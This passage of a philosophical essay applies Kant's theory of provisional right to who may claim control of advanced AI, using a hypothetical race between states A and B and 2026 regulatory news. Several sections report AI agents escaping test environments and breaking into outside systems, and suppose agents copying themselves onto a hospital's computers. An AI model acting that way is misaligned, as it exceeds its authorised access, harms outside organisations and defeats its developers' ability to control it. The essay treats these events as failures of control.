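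Suppose a developer became so powerful that its government could no longer make it obey. It would have escaped the law in fact, but it could not claim provisional possession of its systems, because such possession has to prepare for a civil condition and this developer would have broken out of one. If the government had collapsed for other reasons, the developer's position would be different, since there would no longer be a civil condition to respect.

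### Developers in different countries

Developers based in different countries may still share a regulator if they sell in the same market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe are therefore subject to a common authority for that part of their business, even though their governments are not subject to one.

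How far this authority extends is disputed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later reported that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. The AI Office asked both companies for information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions, and that some experts think it does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a broader view, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

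In November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said formal investigations could follow. By then the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had broken the Act.

Even if the official is right, a developer may have few or no obligations to the AI Office for a system that it keeps in its own country, under control and off the European market. A developer's lead may consist largely of such unreleased systems. The AI Office can regulate what two rivals sell in Europe, but it has no authority to decide which of them may build the more powerful system or how long either may keep it.

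### States and other states

No one has that authority over the United States and China either. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that they expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and would set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview Bessent gave after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the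 best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi spoke more generally, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), calling for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

These understandings commit only the two governments, and no one else can enforce them. Suppose China let an AI system direct a small naval blockade and denied that this was a major military operation. The United States could disagree, but neither government would have to accept the other's interpretation, and no court could rule on it for both. The warning channel would help each government learn more about what the other was doing, but it would not give either one a right that a third party could enforce.

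Kant's league would go further than the dialogue, because its members would defend one another against attack, but even they would be free to withdraw. By Kant's standard, the dialogue takes place within a state of nature. It is harder to say how much more than a league an adequate international authority would need to be, but it would at least need the power to make decisions.

The lack of law between states also weakens law within them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A legislature may have full authority over its own developers and still decline to use it for fear of foreign ones. This is one way the damage Kant predicts in §43 can spread from one level of law to another. A developer can also argue that its legislature has good reason not to restrain it alone, which is a better argument than claiming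 that there is no law at home. But weighing that argument is up to the legislature, and the developer must accept its answer.

### Controllers and people in other countries

A teacher in a country without an advanced AI system can appeal to her own courts, but those courts have little power over whoever controls such a system abroad. Kant takes the Roman formula "Do wrong to no one" to mean that people should avoid all society if they cannot otherwise avoid wronging others. If they cannot avoid society, they must enter one in which what belongs to each person can be secured against everyone else.

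A hermit could fulfil this duty by keeping away from people, but the controller of an advanced AI system probably cannot, because the system can affect people who never chose to deal with it. According to Punto Informatico, agents that escaped their developers' control attacked European and Australian sites as well as American ones. The owner of an Australian site might sue the developer in an American court, so there may be a judge to rule on the damage. But the judge would apply laws that Australians had no part in making, and the ruling would not settle who should control the system in future.

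On that question, the teacher and the site owner are in a state of nature with the controller. The controller may therefore claim the system provisionally in relation to them, but this does not permit the controller to endanger them, because their innate right is never provisional.

### What the lack of assurance excuses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules the company wrote for itself about developing and releasing more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

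Kant seems to excuse this in §42, where he says that nobody has to keep off another's possessions without equal assurance in return. He adds that nobody has to wait to learn the other's intentions from bitter experience. A company that paused while its rivals kept training would be like Karl if he stayed off Ruth's field with no guarantee that she would stay off his meadow. Anthropic also did not clearly break a promise to anyone in particular. Kant holds that a promise gives someone a right only if that person accepts it, and the company had made a public pledge that it could revise.

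However, §42 concerns restraint towards other people's possessions. A company that trains its own model takes nothing from its competitors, so it needs no excuse to give them. A pause would mostly protect members of the public. A bus driver, for example, has no rival model and cannot join the race, so Anthropic has no further assurance to demand from her. If training an unsafe system would wrong her, it would do so even when another company is reckless.

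Kant's remarks on necessity support this. He imagines a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. Kant thinks the law cannot usefully punish this man, because the threat of an uncertain punishment could not have deterred him when he was otherwise certain to drown. But Kant denies that necessity makes the act lawful. A company that fears falling behind has a much weaker plea of necessity than the drowning man.

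Anthropic's defenders could reply that the public would be in more danger if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. They may be right, and a legislature should take the point seriously. But a developer that relies on this argument decides for itself how careful it is, how careless the others are, and whether its lead is significant. Its competitors can make the same judgements in their own favour. If every developer adopted this policy, only the one in front would have to pause, and it could honestly believe that its lead was too small to require it.

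Whether competition takes place without law also depends on who the competitor is. Congress could require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause on the same terms, so their lack of assurance about one another is a gap in the law that Congress can fill. Until it does, each company may reasonably object to being the only one to stop, but none can treat the others as if they were all in a state of nature. If the competitor is in China, no legislature can give both sides that assurance, so §42 applies more directly.

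Even there, Kant treats the lack of assurance as a reason to leave the state of nature, not as a reason to carry on as before. Under what he calls the postulate of public right, people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave that state and enter a condition under law. Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence for the postulate. Its original pledge could never have given competitors much assurance, because the company could withdraw it. A developer that cites its rivals' freedom as a reason not to pause therefore has a reason to want a law that would bind both it and its rivals.

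### The relations in the running case

In the running case, A's claim to control the system has a different standing in each relation.

| Relation | Who could settle control for both sides | Can there be a provisional claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A's developer and a rival in A | A's legislature and courts | No |
| A's developer and A's government | A's public institutions | No |
| A's developer and B's developer | Nobody, except for products they sell in a shared market | Yes, but it depends on A |
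| State A and state B | Nobody | Yes |
| The controller and people in countries with no such system | Nobody | Yes, but not against their innate right |

A's developer cannot take a dispute with B's developer to an international authority if A's government forbids it, so the developer's claim against its rival depends on A. The developer may have good title to the weights under A's law, but that title is only provisional in relation to B and its citizens, and A's government decides whether anyone else may rule on it. The provisional claim therefore belongs to A at least as much as to the developer, and the developer cannot use it to resist an order from A's legislature to share the system or shut it down.

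Suppose that ten of the 40 states joining B in month 4 have a regulator like the AI Office, and that A's developer sells its older models in those states. The developer must answer to that regulator for those models. Its unreleased system remains outside the regulator's authority, so A can still claim that system provisionally against all ten states.

The proposal in month 4 does not change this, because it only offers to create an authority. A and the other 41 states remain in a state of nature until a body exists that can make rules for all of them, apply those rules to disputes, and enforce its decisions. A state that stayed outside such a body would still be in a state of nature with the states that joined.

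## Whether control of advanced AI is the kind of thing that can be acquired

Even where no common authority exists, a claimant can provisionally hold only the kind of thing that people can have a right to. Ruth can claim a field, but she can't claim the weather over it or Karl's obedience. "Control of advanced AI" loosely refers to several things, and Kant's account of acquisition covers only some of them. In the running case, A's control divides as follows.

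| Part of A's control | Kind of object | What A can claim against other states |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Things | A provisional right to those it holds |
| Model weights | Things, so far as they sit on particular machines | A provisional right to the machines, but not to the numbers |
| Staff contracts | Promised actions | Nothing, since only the staff made promises |
| Ability to shut rivals out | Partly an aspect of owning things, partly no object at all | A right to keep rivals off its machines, but not to stop them building their own |
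| Power to set terms for everyone | None of the three kinds | Nothing |

### Machines, weights and staff

In §10 Kant says that something can be acquired by one person acting alone, by two people through agreement, or by all the members of a community together through law. Someone who takes a thing first acts alone, and Kant allows that kind of acquisition only for physical things, so nobody becomes entitled to another person's work, or to a position over another person, by taking it first.

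Chips and data centres are physical things. A's developer bought its chips, so it got its title from the sellers. That title is conclusive under A's law and provisional towards B. A developer that rents its computing capacity has a weaker right. In §31 Kant discusses a landlord who sells a house before the tenant's lease expires. He thinks that in principle the sale ends the lease, because the tenant has a right only against the landlord, while the buyer has a right to the house itself. The tenant can claim compensation but can't insist on staying. A developer that trains its models in another company's data centre is in the tenant's position, and could lose the use of the machines without anyone taking anything it owned.

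Staff contracts give the developer a right to promised actions. Kant says that nobody can acquire such a right by a one-sided act (§18) and that it holds only against the person who made the promise (§20). If an engineer leaves A's developer for B's, her old employer may have a claim against her, but B's developer promised it nothing. Kant also denies that a contract can transfer someone's whole freedom, because someone with no freedom could no longer owe anything under the contract. He is writing about household servants, whose contracts he says must be for a limited time, but the point applies at least as strongly to engineers. Part of any developer's control therefore depends on people who are free to leave.

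The weights are harder to classify because Kant says in §17 that only a physical thing can be property. Each copy of the weights is stored on a physical drive, but the weights themselves are a list of numbers that can be on many drives at once.

In §31 Kant considers one kind of object that people copy, the book. He grants that a book is a mechanical product, which anyone with a rightful copy can imitate. He still condemns unauthorised printing, because a book is also a speech that the author addresses to the public through a publisher. The pirate speaks in the author's name without permission and takes profits that belong to the authorised publisher. This argument is hard to extend to weights, which are not a speech to anybody. A state that ran copied weights on its own machines, under its own name, would not be speaking for the developer. It would come closer to Kant's pirate if it passed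 off the model's answers as the developer's.

In a state of nature, then, A's claim to the weights amounts to a claim to the particular machines that hold them. The break-in that B's intelligence service considers in month 2 would still violate that claim, at least if A has met the conditions for provisional right. To copy the weights, the agents would have to make A's machines carry out their commands, so they would be using the machines without A's consent even if they never entered the building.

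The claim gives A little help once someone else has a copy of the weights. Kant defines a right to a thing in §11 as one that holds against whoever possesses it, so Ruth could demand a stolen plough back from a stranger who had bought it innocently. Suppose B's agents pass a copy of the weights to a third state, which knows nothing of the theft and stores them on its own drives. A still has its machines and its own copy, so it could object to the third state's use of the weights only under something like a patent or trade secrets law that bound them both, and they have no common legislature to enact one.

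All of this assumes that an AI system is a thing. Kant says in §28 that parents may not regard a child as something they made and therefore own, because the child is a free being. If an AI system were a free being in his sense, nobody could own it, not even its builder. If Nath is right that machines cannot be moral agents, this difficulty does not arise.

### Shutting rivals out

Keeping B off A's machines is part of what it means for A to have them. A would need a separate right to stop B from building machines and models of its own, and Kant's remarks about land in §15 count against such a right. He asks whether someone may keep others from taking possession of a piece of land, so that it stays ownerless for good. He answers that this is impossible as a principle, because the person keeping others off must be standing on some land himself, and others could have kept him off that. If A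 claimed a general right to prevent the building of advanced AI, it would have to admit that others could rightfully have stopped A from building its own.

In the same section, Kant denies that hunters may force their way of using land on herders, or herders theirs on farmers, as long as each group stays within its own boundaries. B's choice to build AI differently, or to use it for purposes A finds foolish, is similar as long as the effects stay within B's boundaries. If they don't, A has a complaint about the effects, and B would have the same complaint about A.

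Ordinary purchases may also shut rivals out. If A's developer buys so many chips that B can find none for sale, each purchase may have been rightful. A's refusal to resell the chips doesn't wrong B either, because Kant's concept of right concerns how one person's choices limit another's freedom and doesn't require anyone to satisfy another's wishes. But owning the chips doesn't give A ownership of B's resulting shortage. If a factory in a third state starts supplying B next spring, A's lead shrinks, but nobody has taken anything from A. The nine-month lead in the running case is likewise a fact about how A's system compares with B's, and A has no right to have that lead continue.

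### The power to set terms for everyone

Suppose A's system becomes so good at finding flaws in software that A could switch off other states' power grids, and A then announces rules about what those states may build. This power is not a physical thing, and the other states haven't promised to obey. If it belongs anywhere among Kant's three kinds of object, it must be other people's status in relation to A. Kant's examples of that kind all come from the household, and he says in §22 that people enter these relations by law, never by one person's act or by contract alone. The 41 governments have not agreed to anything, and even a servant who has agreed to serve keeps a say in what counts as abuse.

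Kant comes closest to discussing such a power in §10, where he remarks that acquiring a public legal order would be an original acquisition, because nothing of the kind could come before it, but that it would have to derive from the wills of all the individuals concerned. People can therefore acquire the power to make law for everyone, but only all of them together. *What is provisional possession?* brings in a related argument from §46. Someone who decides about another person can always wrong him, whereas nobody wrongs himself by what he decides for himself, so the paper concludes that only a united and self-legislating will may legitimately put obligations on everybody. A would be deciding about others however early it arrived, and so could wrong them.

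A's supporters could object that Ruth also sets terms for other people. When she stakes out her field, she gives Karl a new duty without asking him. If she can do this provisionally, it may seem arbitrary to deny A the same power on a larger scale.

But Ruth relies on a rule that gives Karl the same power. He can stake out the meadow, and then she must keep off it. Her claim also covers only one field and leaves him to decide what to do everywhere else. State A, however, would be claiming the power to decide what duties other states have, including duties A hasn't thought of yet. It could not allow B the same power, since two states can't each have the final say over the other. A claim to rule therefore violates Kant's principle of innate equality even in a state of nature, and no later conduct by A could turn it into a provisional right.

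A further objection comes from the existence of states. Governments gained power over their territories without asking everyone, and Kant says that what states acquire is theirs provisionally until a universal union exists. Some accounts of provisional right explicitly include sovereignty and territory as well as property. If A can be provisionally sovereign over its land, perhaps it can be provisionally sovereign over AI.

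In making a territorial claim, however, a state asks its neighbours only to leave it alone, and each of them can ask the same in return. Its authority over its own inhabitants rests on the public law they all live under. A's rules for B's engineers would have neither basis, because B's engineers don't live under A's law and A would not be asking to be left alone.

A can attach conditions to the use of its system without claiming to rule. For example, it could offer a foreign hospital access on condition that nobody there uses the system to design a pathogen. The hospital may refuse, and if it accepts, A has a contractual right against it. But if A threatened to black out a country unless its parliament repealed a law, it would not be making an offer, because it has no right to cause the blackout.

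Dependence makes some cases less clear. A country's hospitals may come to rely on A's system, and A may then threaten to withdraw it unless the country supports A in a trade dispute. On Kant's account, the withdrawal wrongs nobody unless a contract forbids it. Many people will find this too lenient, and a legislature with authority over both sides would have good reason to regulate such terms. Still, A has no right to keep the country dependent. The country can find another supplier, or help found an authority that limits what A may demand, without taking anything that belongs to A.

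### What the word "provisional" applies to

A defender of A could try to avoid this classification by using the word "provisional" more broadly. Elisabeth Ellis, in *Kant's Politics* (2005), applies Kant's notion of provisional right to existing institutions and practices that are consistent with the possibility of progress. She treats it as a broad standard for judging politics that takes account of history and geography. By that standard, A's whole position, including its power over other states, might count as provisional as long as it left room for progress.

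Heather M. Roff's book *Global Justice, Kant and the Responsibility to Protect: A Provisional Duty* (2013) is about the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its own people from atrocities. Roff holds that duties of justice in a state of nature are provisional because they depend on whether the agents can carry them out.

The objection to both uses is that Kant calls only acquired rights provisional, and has a reason for doing so. When Ruth has a provisional right to the strip of scrub, it is unsettled whether her claim will stand against competing ones, and only public law can settle it for everybody. A duty that someone currently can't perform is not unsettled in this way. A debtor who can't pay this month still owes the money. If depending on the agent's abilities made a duty provisional, almost every duty would be provisional, and the word would hardly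 distinguish one from another. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant also permits a ruler to delay returning what he should not have acquired, but this is a third case, because it concerns the timing of a reform.

The objection is persuasive as an account of Kant's vocabulary. An AI developer that adopted the wider usage could call its duty not to endanger the public provisional and delay fulfilling it until its rivals accepted the same duty. Kant's usage rules this out because the duty corresponds to the public's innate right, which is never provisional.

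Ellis's standard may still help people decide which imperfect institutions to support. For example, the dialogue on AI between the United States and China deserves support because it is consistent with progress, but neither government owns the dialogue or can order others to keep away from it. Similarly, if A's position met Ellis's standard, that would be a reason to tolerate or reform it rather than replace it at once, but B would not have a duty to leave anything alone.

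Messina, in *Political Obligations and Provisional Rights*, follows Ellis in arguing that external rights in our world are always provisional and never become conclusive. This changes how long a right stays provisional, but the rights are still acquired, so the objection about vocabulary does not apply to him. Messina also separates two levels of assessment: provisional right, which emphasises the rule of law's importance for freedom, and conclusive right, which also requires that the law use force only to make people's freedom mutually consistent.

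If Messina is right, A could say that its control of the system is no more provisional than a baker's ownership of an oven, but this would not help A much because A and B, unlike the baker and his customers, are not subject to the same court.

### How far AI resembles land

Kant develops his theory of acquisition mainly for land, and he argues in §12 that the first thing anyone acquires must be land. Movable things rest on the ground, and if nobody owned the ground, anyone could clear them away to occupy the spot. AI depends on land in the same way, since every data centre stands on land. But unlike AI, land existed before anyone took it, there is a fixed amount of it, and Kant holds that everyone originally possesses it in common.

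Kant uses "common possession" to mean that everyone has a right to be wherever nature or chance has put them, and that all these places are connected because the earth is a globe. On an endless plain, people could have scattered and never needed common rules. He doesn't mean that early peoples pooled their fields, which he calls a fiction. According to §11, only common possession explains how someone who uses Ruth's field in her absence can wrong her. Her exclusive use of the field is a share in something that everyone, including Karl, already had a stake in.

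Nobody had a stake in A's AI system before it existed. On Kant's theory this weakens A's case, though A may think it helps because A took nothing from a common stock. Without an original common possession, nothing connects A's act with anyone else's will, and it is hard to see how the act could put B under a duty. A can supply this connection for its machines, which are made of materials from the earth and stand on it, but not for the weights. Someone might propose that human writing, from which language models learn, is also a common possession. Kant suggests nothing of the kind, and the proposal would give the whole public a stake in the system, which A is unlikely to want.

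The analogy is weaker still because weights can be copied. In §16 Kant says that unless a law assigned particular parts of the land to particular people, their wills would inevitably conflict and nobody could use it. Ruth and Karl can't both use the same strip, one for barley and the other for grazing, but a hundred laboratories can run copies of the same weights without interfering with each other. The postulate in §2, that usable things must be ownable, excludes any principle that would put usable things beyond use, and weights would still be usable if nobody owned them. The postulate therefore supports owning chips, which can perform only so many calculations at once, much more strongly than it supports owning weights.

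Developers will reply that nobody would spend heavily on training a model that anyone could copy. That may well be a good reason for a legislature to grant them exclusive rights, as it does with patents, but it doesn't show that they already have such rights against people outside the legislature's authority. The danger that copies will reach people who would use them to cause harm is a reason for somebody to guard the weights closely, but the guard need not own them, just as a bank doesn't own what its customers leave in the vault.

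The analogy holds better for the shape of the earth. An AI system connected to the internet can affect people in every country, and they cannot avoid its controller, just as people on a globe cannot avoid one another. For Kant, such unavoidable contact obliges people to enter a legal order together. It gives A a duty towards the people its system can reach, but it does not oblige them to respect A's control.

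Kant's discussion of land also suggests that an agreement not to build some powerful kind of AI need not violate the postulate, even if the postulate forbids putting usable things out of reach. In §15, he says that two neighbouring states may leave a strip of land empty to keep themselves apart. The strip then belongs to both in common, because separating them is a way of using it. A and B could similarly agree that neither will train a system beyond a certain size. They would be deciding together what to do with something they could both use, and they could later decide otherwise. But A could not unilaterally declare such a limit for B. Kant says in §6 that only a contract among the people who hold land can close it to every private owner.

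### What remains of "we built it"

A developer is likely to object to these comparisons with land by saying that it built its system rather than found it, and so the system belongs to it. Locke would have had some sympathy with this argument, but Kant has almost none. In §15 he says that people need not cultivate land to acquire it. Building, ploughing and draining only show that somebody has taken possession, and other signs would show it with less trouble. He adds in §17 that a person who works on land that already belongs to someone else loses his labour to the owner.

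Kant thinks so many people believe otherwise because they unconsciously treat things as persons, as if a field owed its service to whoever had ploughed it. But only people have duties to one another, and Ruth's ploughing involves only her and the soil, so it doesn't by itself put anyone under a duty.

The developer can answer that land existed before anyone ploughed it, whereas the trained model did not exist before the training. This is a fair reply to Kant's argument that nobody acquires a thing merely by changing its features, but it does not affect his other argument. However hard the developer worked, the effort alone can't have given B a duty, because B took no part in it. Training also physically changes the state of some drives, so even under the argument about features, the result would belong to whoever owns the drives. A developer that trained its model on rented machines would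 have to rely on its rental contract.

It is also unclear who "we" are. Engineers designed the system, other workers labelled its data, and a vast number of people wrote the text from which it learned. If labour created ownership, all of them could ask for a share. The company can reply that it paid its engineers, and Kant would accept that, since he regards hired work as letting another person use one's powers for a price. But then the company is relying on its contracts, and most of the writers never signed one. Kant's rule about combined materials does not settle their position. He says in §17 that whatever can't be separated from my thing without substantially altering it is mine, as gilding belongs to the owner of the gilded object. The rule presupposes that one of the two things is clearly the main one, which is less clear with a company's machines and other people's writing.

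Building the system does show that the developer took control and means to keep it, just as Ruth showed by clearing her field. It may also support what Kant calls a claim of equity, a claim of right that no court can enforce because nothing fixes what is due. He imagines a partner in a trading company who agreed to equal profits but did more than the others, and lost more as a result. In fairness the partner should receive more than an equal share, but the contract gives a judge no figure to award. A developer whose system passed into public hands could make the same kind of claim for its years of work. Kant lets the Crown compensate people for losses in its service even when strict right would allow it to refuse, so a public authority could choose to compensate the developer, but the developer could not insist on it.

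### Holding what one cannot direct

A claimant must also have the object in its power. Kant says in §15 that people can take possession of land only as far as they can defend it, and he imagines the soil telling them, "If you cannot protect me, neither can you command me." A coastal state owns the sea as far as its cannon can reach, but nobody owns the open sea, because there is nowhere to hold it from. *What is provisional possession?* points to a similar condition in §6, that an external object counts as mine only in so far as I control it. An AI developer can meet this condition for a system on its own machines, but not for AI research as a whole, which is much more like the open sea.

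Controlling land only requires keeping other people out, because land does not act. An AI system can act, so its controller must also be able to direct it, and a developer may be able to do one but not the other. In 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems without their developers' authorisation. The problem was the behaviour of the developers' own systems, and it would have arisen even if no rival had ever tried to steal a model.

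These events don't show that the developers had stopped holding their models. Kant mentions that in Mongolia a man whose horse runs away may bring it back, because it is still his. A farmer still owns a bull that breaks through a fence, and has to pay for the damage. The agents also escaped during tests, where developers expect some failures. It is reasonable to conclude that a developer can store, run and usually stop such a system, but can't guarantee that it will stay within its limits.

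That is a serious weakness in a provisional claim, because Karl has to keep off Ruth's field only if she gives him the same assurance about his meadow. If her bull gets into the meadow every few weeks, he can rely less on her assurance, even if she means well, and he may ask for a stronger fence before he agrees to anything. A developer that wants other states to leave its machines alone has to offer the same for theirs, and it can't honestly do so while its agents may enter their networks against its instructions. It can still offer to shut the agents down, report what happened and pay for the damage. A company that could no longer even shut down the system it built would have no control left to claim.

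Suppose that in month 3 of the running case, A's developer finds that agents from one of its tests have copied themselves onto a hospital's computers in one of the 40 states. The hospital may delete them without asking A, because Kant holds that a person can keep a movable thing as his own on someone else's land only by contract, and the hospital made none. He does say that cargo washed up on a beach still belongs to its owner. But that owner would lose the cargo if the finder burned it, whereas the developer still has the original system after the hospital wipes its machines, so A keeps its claim to the original. If the developer can't tell whether other copies are running elsewhere, however, A cannot claim to control those copies, and A has less to offer the next state that asks for an assurance.

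## Whether the way control was gained rules out a claim

A developer that stole its machines has no claim to them, however firmly it controls them. Kant says in §14 that taking possession of a thing is compatible with everyone else's freedom only if the taker is the first to do so.

### Being first

In §10 Kant quotes the Roman maxim that whoever is earlier in time has the stronger right. Taking a thing that already belongs to another person, unlike taking an unowned thing, interferes with that person's freedom. If Karl had pulled up Ruth's stakes one winter and put in his own, he would have controlled the field and shown that he meant to keep it, but he would still have had no claim, because he knew that she was there before him.

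Priority in time therefore rules out people who can't claim in good faith to have been first, but it can leave more than one claimant. Suppose Ruth and Karl had entered the valley from opposite ends on the same morning, and each had begun clearing the same strip without seeing the other. Both could claim in good faith to have been first, and only a court could choose between them.

In AI, the rule settles less than a leading developer might hope. It applies to particular objects, and the system that B will finish nine months after A's is a different object on different machines. Having a similar system first doesn't make A the first to take B's. The rule also doesn't apply to the chips, because A's developer bought them.

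A legislature can give more weight to being first. According to Playtech's *OpenAI și Anthropic, date în judecată pentru tehnologia din spatele ChatGPT* (2026), Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued OpenAI and Anthropic in an American federal court on 12 November. Flinn alleges that they infringe five patents on neural networks, filed in 2015 and 2016. If Flinn wins, the companies may have to pay even if they developed the methods independently. Being first with an idea creates this obligation only because of patent law. A and B share no legislature, so whichever has an idea second owes the other nothing for it.

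### How much a first taker may take

Kant's remark that people may take as much land as they can defend (6:265) seems to set no other limit on how much they may take. A settler with a rifle on high ground could claim a whole valley, and a state with the best security could claim every unowned resource that AI development might need.

The remark more plausibly states a maximum. People can't hold land beyond their power to defend it, but it doesn't follow that they may hold all the land they can defend. Later in the same section, Kant says that first acquisition is one of the hardest problems to solve because the quantity people can acquire is indefinite. If the power to defend land settled the quantity, the problem would be fairly easy, since anyone could measure the range of a cannon. Improvements in cannons and disagreements about who could hold what might make it harder, but a rule that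 gave people more land whenever they bought a more powerful cannon would still make the right depend on force.

The innate right to freedom sets one firm limit on what Ruth can claim. Everyone has a right to be wherever nature or chance has put them, so she can't claim the ground under Karl's feet, even if she could defend it. Kant doesn't say whether she could claim everything else. But the best answer to Karl's complaint about her first field was that he could take land by the same rule, and that answer wouldn't work if she had left him nothing to take. So a claim to everything else probably fails. Kant doesn't say how much she could claim between one field and the whole valley, and a legislature would have to set that limit.

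Kant's discussion of states in §56 also counts against the generous reading. He thinks that a state can injure a weaker neighbour merely by becoming formidable, for example by acquiring territory. He even allows the neighbour to attack first in a state of nature. That conclusion is alarming, but if the size of a holding can give others a complaint, as his premise implies, the ability to defend that holding can't be enough to make it rightful.

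### Colonies and the good of the world

In §15 Kant asks whether settlers who have chosen to live near another people may force that people into a civil union, or found colonies by deceptive purchase. He considers the usual defence that large regions would otherwise have stayed without civilised inhabitants and the purpose of creation would have failed. He calls this defence a "flimsy veil of injustice" and says it lets a good end justify any means.

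Kant returns to the subject in §62, where he says that people may visit any part of the earth and try to establish relations with its inhabitants, but need a contract to settle on another people's territory. They may settle nearby without one if they stay far enough away that neither side restricts the other. Where the inhabitants herd or hunt over large areas, newcomers may obtain land only by a contract that does not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance of what they are giving up. Kant considers the excuse that conquest benefits the world, by civilising some peoples or by giving criminals a chance to reform in a place like New Holland, now Australia. He answers that such purposes do not make the means just.

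Kant then states a better objection, that if everyone had been so scrupulous about using force to found a legal order, the whole earth might still be lawless. He compares this to the revolutionary's claim that the people may use force to replace a corrupt constitution. He rejects both arguments, which would permit injustice once so that justice can flourish afterwards.

Some people argue similarly that a responsible developer must win the AI race before a worse one does. Bessent offered a mild version when he said that American laboratories needed their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kant's objection to colonies does not apply to much of this argument, because a developer that trains a model on its own machines has not acquired anything wrongfully, although it may still have to answer for the danger. The objection does apply when someone uses the argument to justify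 stealing a rival's weights or sabotaging its data centre, because the developer's good purpose gives it no claim to what it gains by such means.

The developer could reply that colonists chose to go abroad, whereas rival developers cannot avoid each other. This difference matters because Kant allows people who cannot avoid each other to use force to bring about a civil condition, so A might be justified in pressing B to accept a common court. But stealing B's weights would make A stronger without creating a court.

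Countries without advanced AI are more like the peoples Kant had in mind. Suppose a controller offers one of them cheap access to its system in return for the medical records of all the country's citizens, and nobody in its government can judge what the records are worth or what the controller could do with them. If the government signed that contract, it would not meet the standard of §62.

The case is harder if the developer is right about its rival. If B's system really would kill millions of people, many would say that A should do whatever it takes to stop it, including theft, and they may be right. But a bystander who wrestles a gun from a murderer doesn't come to own the gun, and should hand it to the police when they arrive. Kant says something close to this about contracts in §18, where someone who is wronged may demand to keep what was already his but can't acquire anything more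 by it. The danger from B could justify stopping B without giving A a right to the system it used or captured in the process.

### Keeping what one should not have acquired

The second preliminary article of Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* forbids states to acquire one another, but lets a state that already holds another delay freeing it until that is safe. So although Kant rejects colonies, he does not seem to require everyone who has gained something wrongly to give it up at once. He describes a state as a society of people whom only the state itself may command, not as a piece of property. He compares it to a tree with its own roots, which another state has no right to treat as a graft.

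Kant explains that the prohibition applies to how something is acquired, not to possessing it. The possession never had a proper title, but public opinion everywhere considered it lawful at the time.

At first this seems inconsistent, because a purchase that gave no right can hardly have made the possession rightful. But a prince can obey a ban on buying provinces by not buying any, whereas to free a province he already rules he has to act, and he may act badly. If he withdraws his judges and police overnight, and the province has no government of its own, its people may end up in civil war or ruled by a worse neighbour, and so lose the freedom that the article is meant to give them. Brecher points to a parallel in the essay's appendix, where Kant lets rulers postpone reforming an unjust constitution if premature reform threatens anarchy, since even a poor legal order is better than none.

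The delay is therefore for the sake of the people who have the complaint. Kant doesn't allow it merely because giving up the province would be expensive for the prince, and he doesn't let the prince buy another province next year and promise to free it later. In a footnote, Kant further restricts the permission to acquisitions that took place in the transition from a state of nature to a civil state and that everyone then regarded as legal. An acquisition made within a civil state must end as soon as someone discovers that it was illegal.

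In a comment on a blog post by Banham (2009), Tim Waligore suggested that the same reasoning covers the third and fourth preliminary articles, on standing armies and on debts that states run up for use against one another. States should not have acquired them, but may be permitted to keep them for a while. Banham agreed that the arguments have a similar structure.

An army is in some ways a better comparison for an advanced AI system than a province. A state raises an army from its own resources and takes nobody's territory, but it frightens its neighbours into raising armies too. By this comparison, A could keep a system that it built in a race that should never have started, so long as it worked towards ending the race. But if A built part of its lead by wronging someone, it must rely on the argument about provinces and accept all the restrictions that come with it.

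### Disputed acquisitions in 2026

The most prominent recent accusations concern distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba in June. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic later said that Moonshot alone had conducted more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, and had sent its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them.

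American authorities have taken the developers' side. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* (Moon, 2026) reports that the FBI and two other agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others in September. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month. These allegations come from one side in a competition and its government, so on Kant's account they have no more authority over China than China's denials would have over the United States.

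The Chinese side has a reasonable point about distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance, rooted in tech hegemony*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the whole industry uses the technique and calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. The fact that the method is common and accepted answers a complaint about distillation itself, but not the complaint about false accounts.

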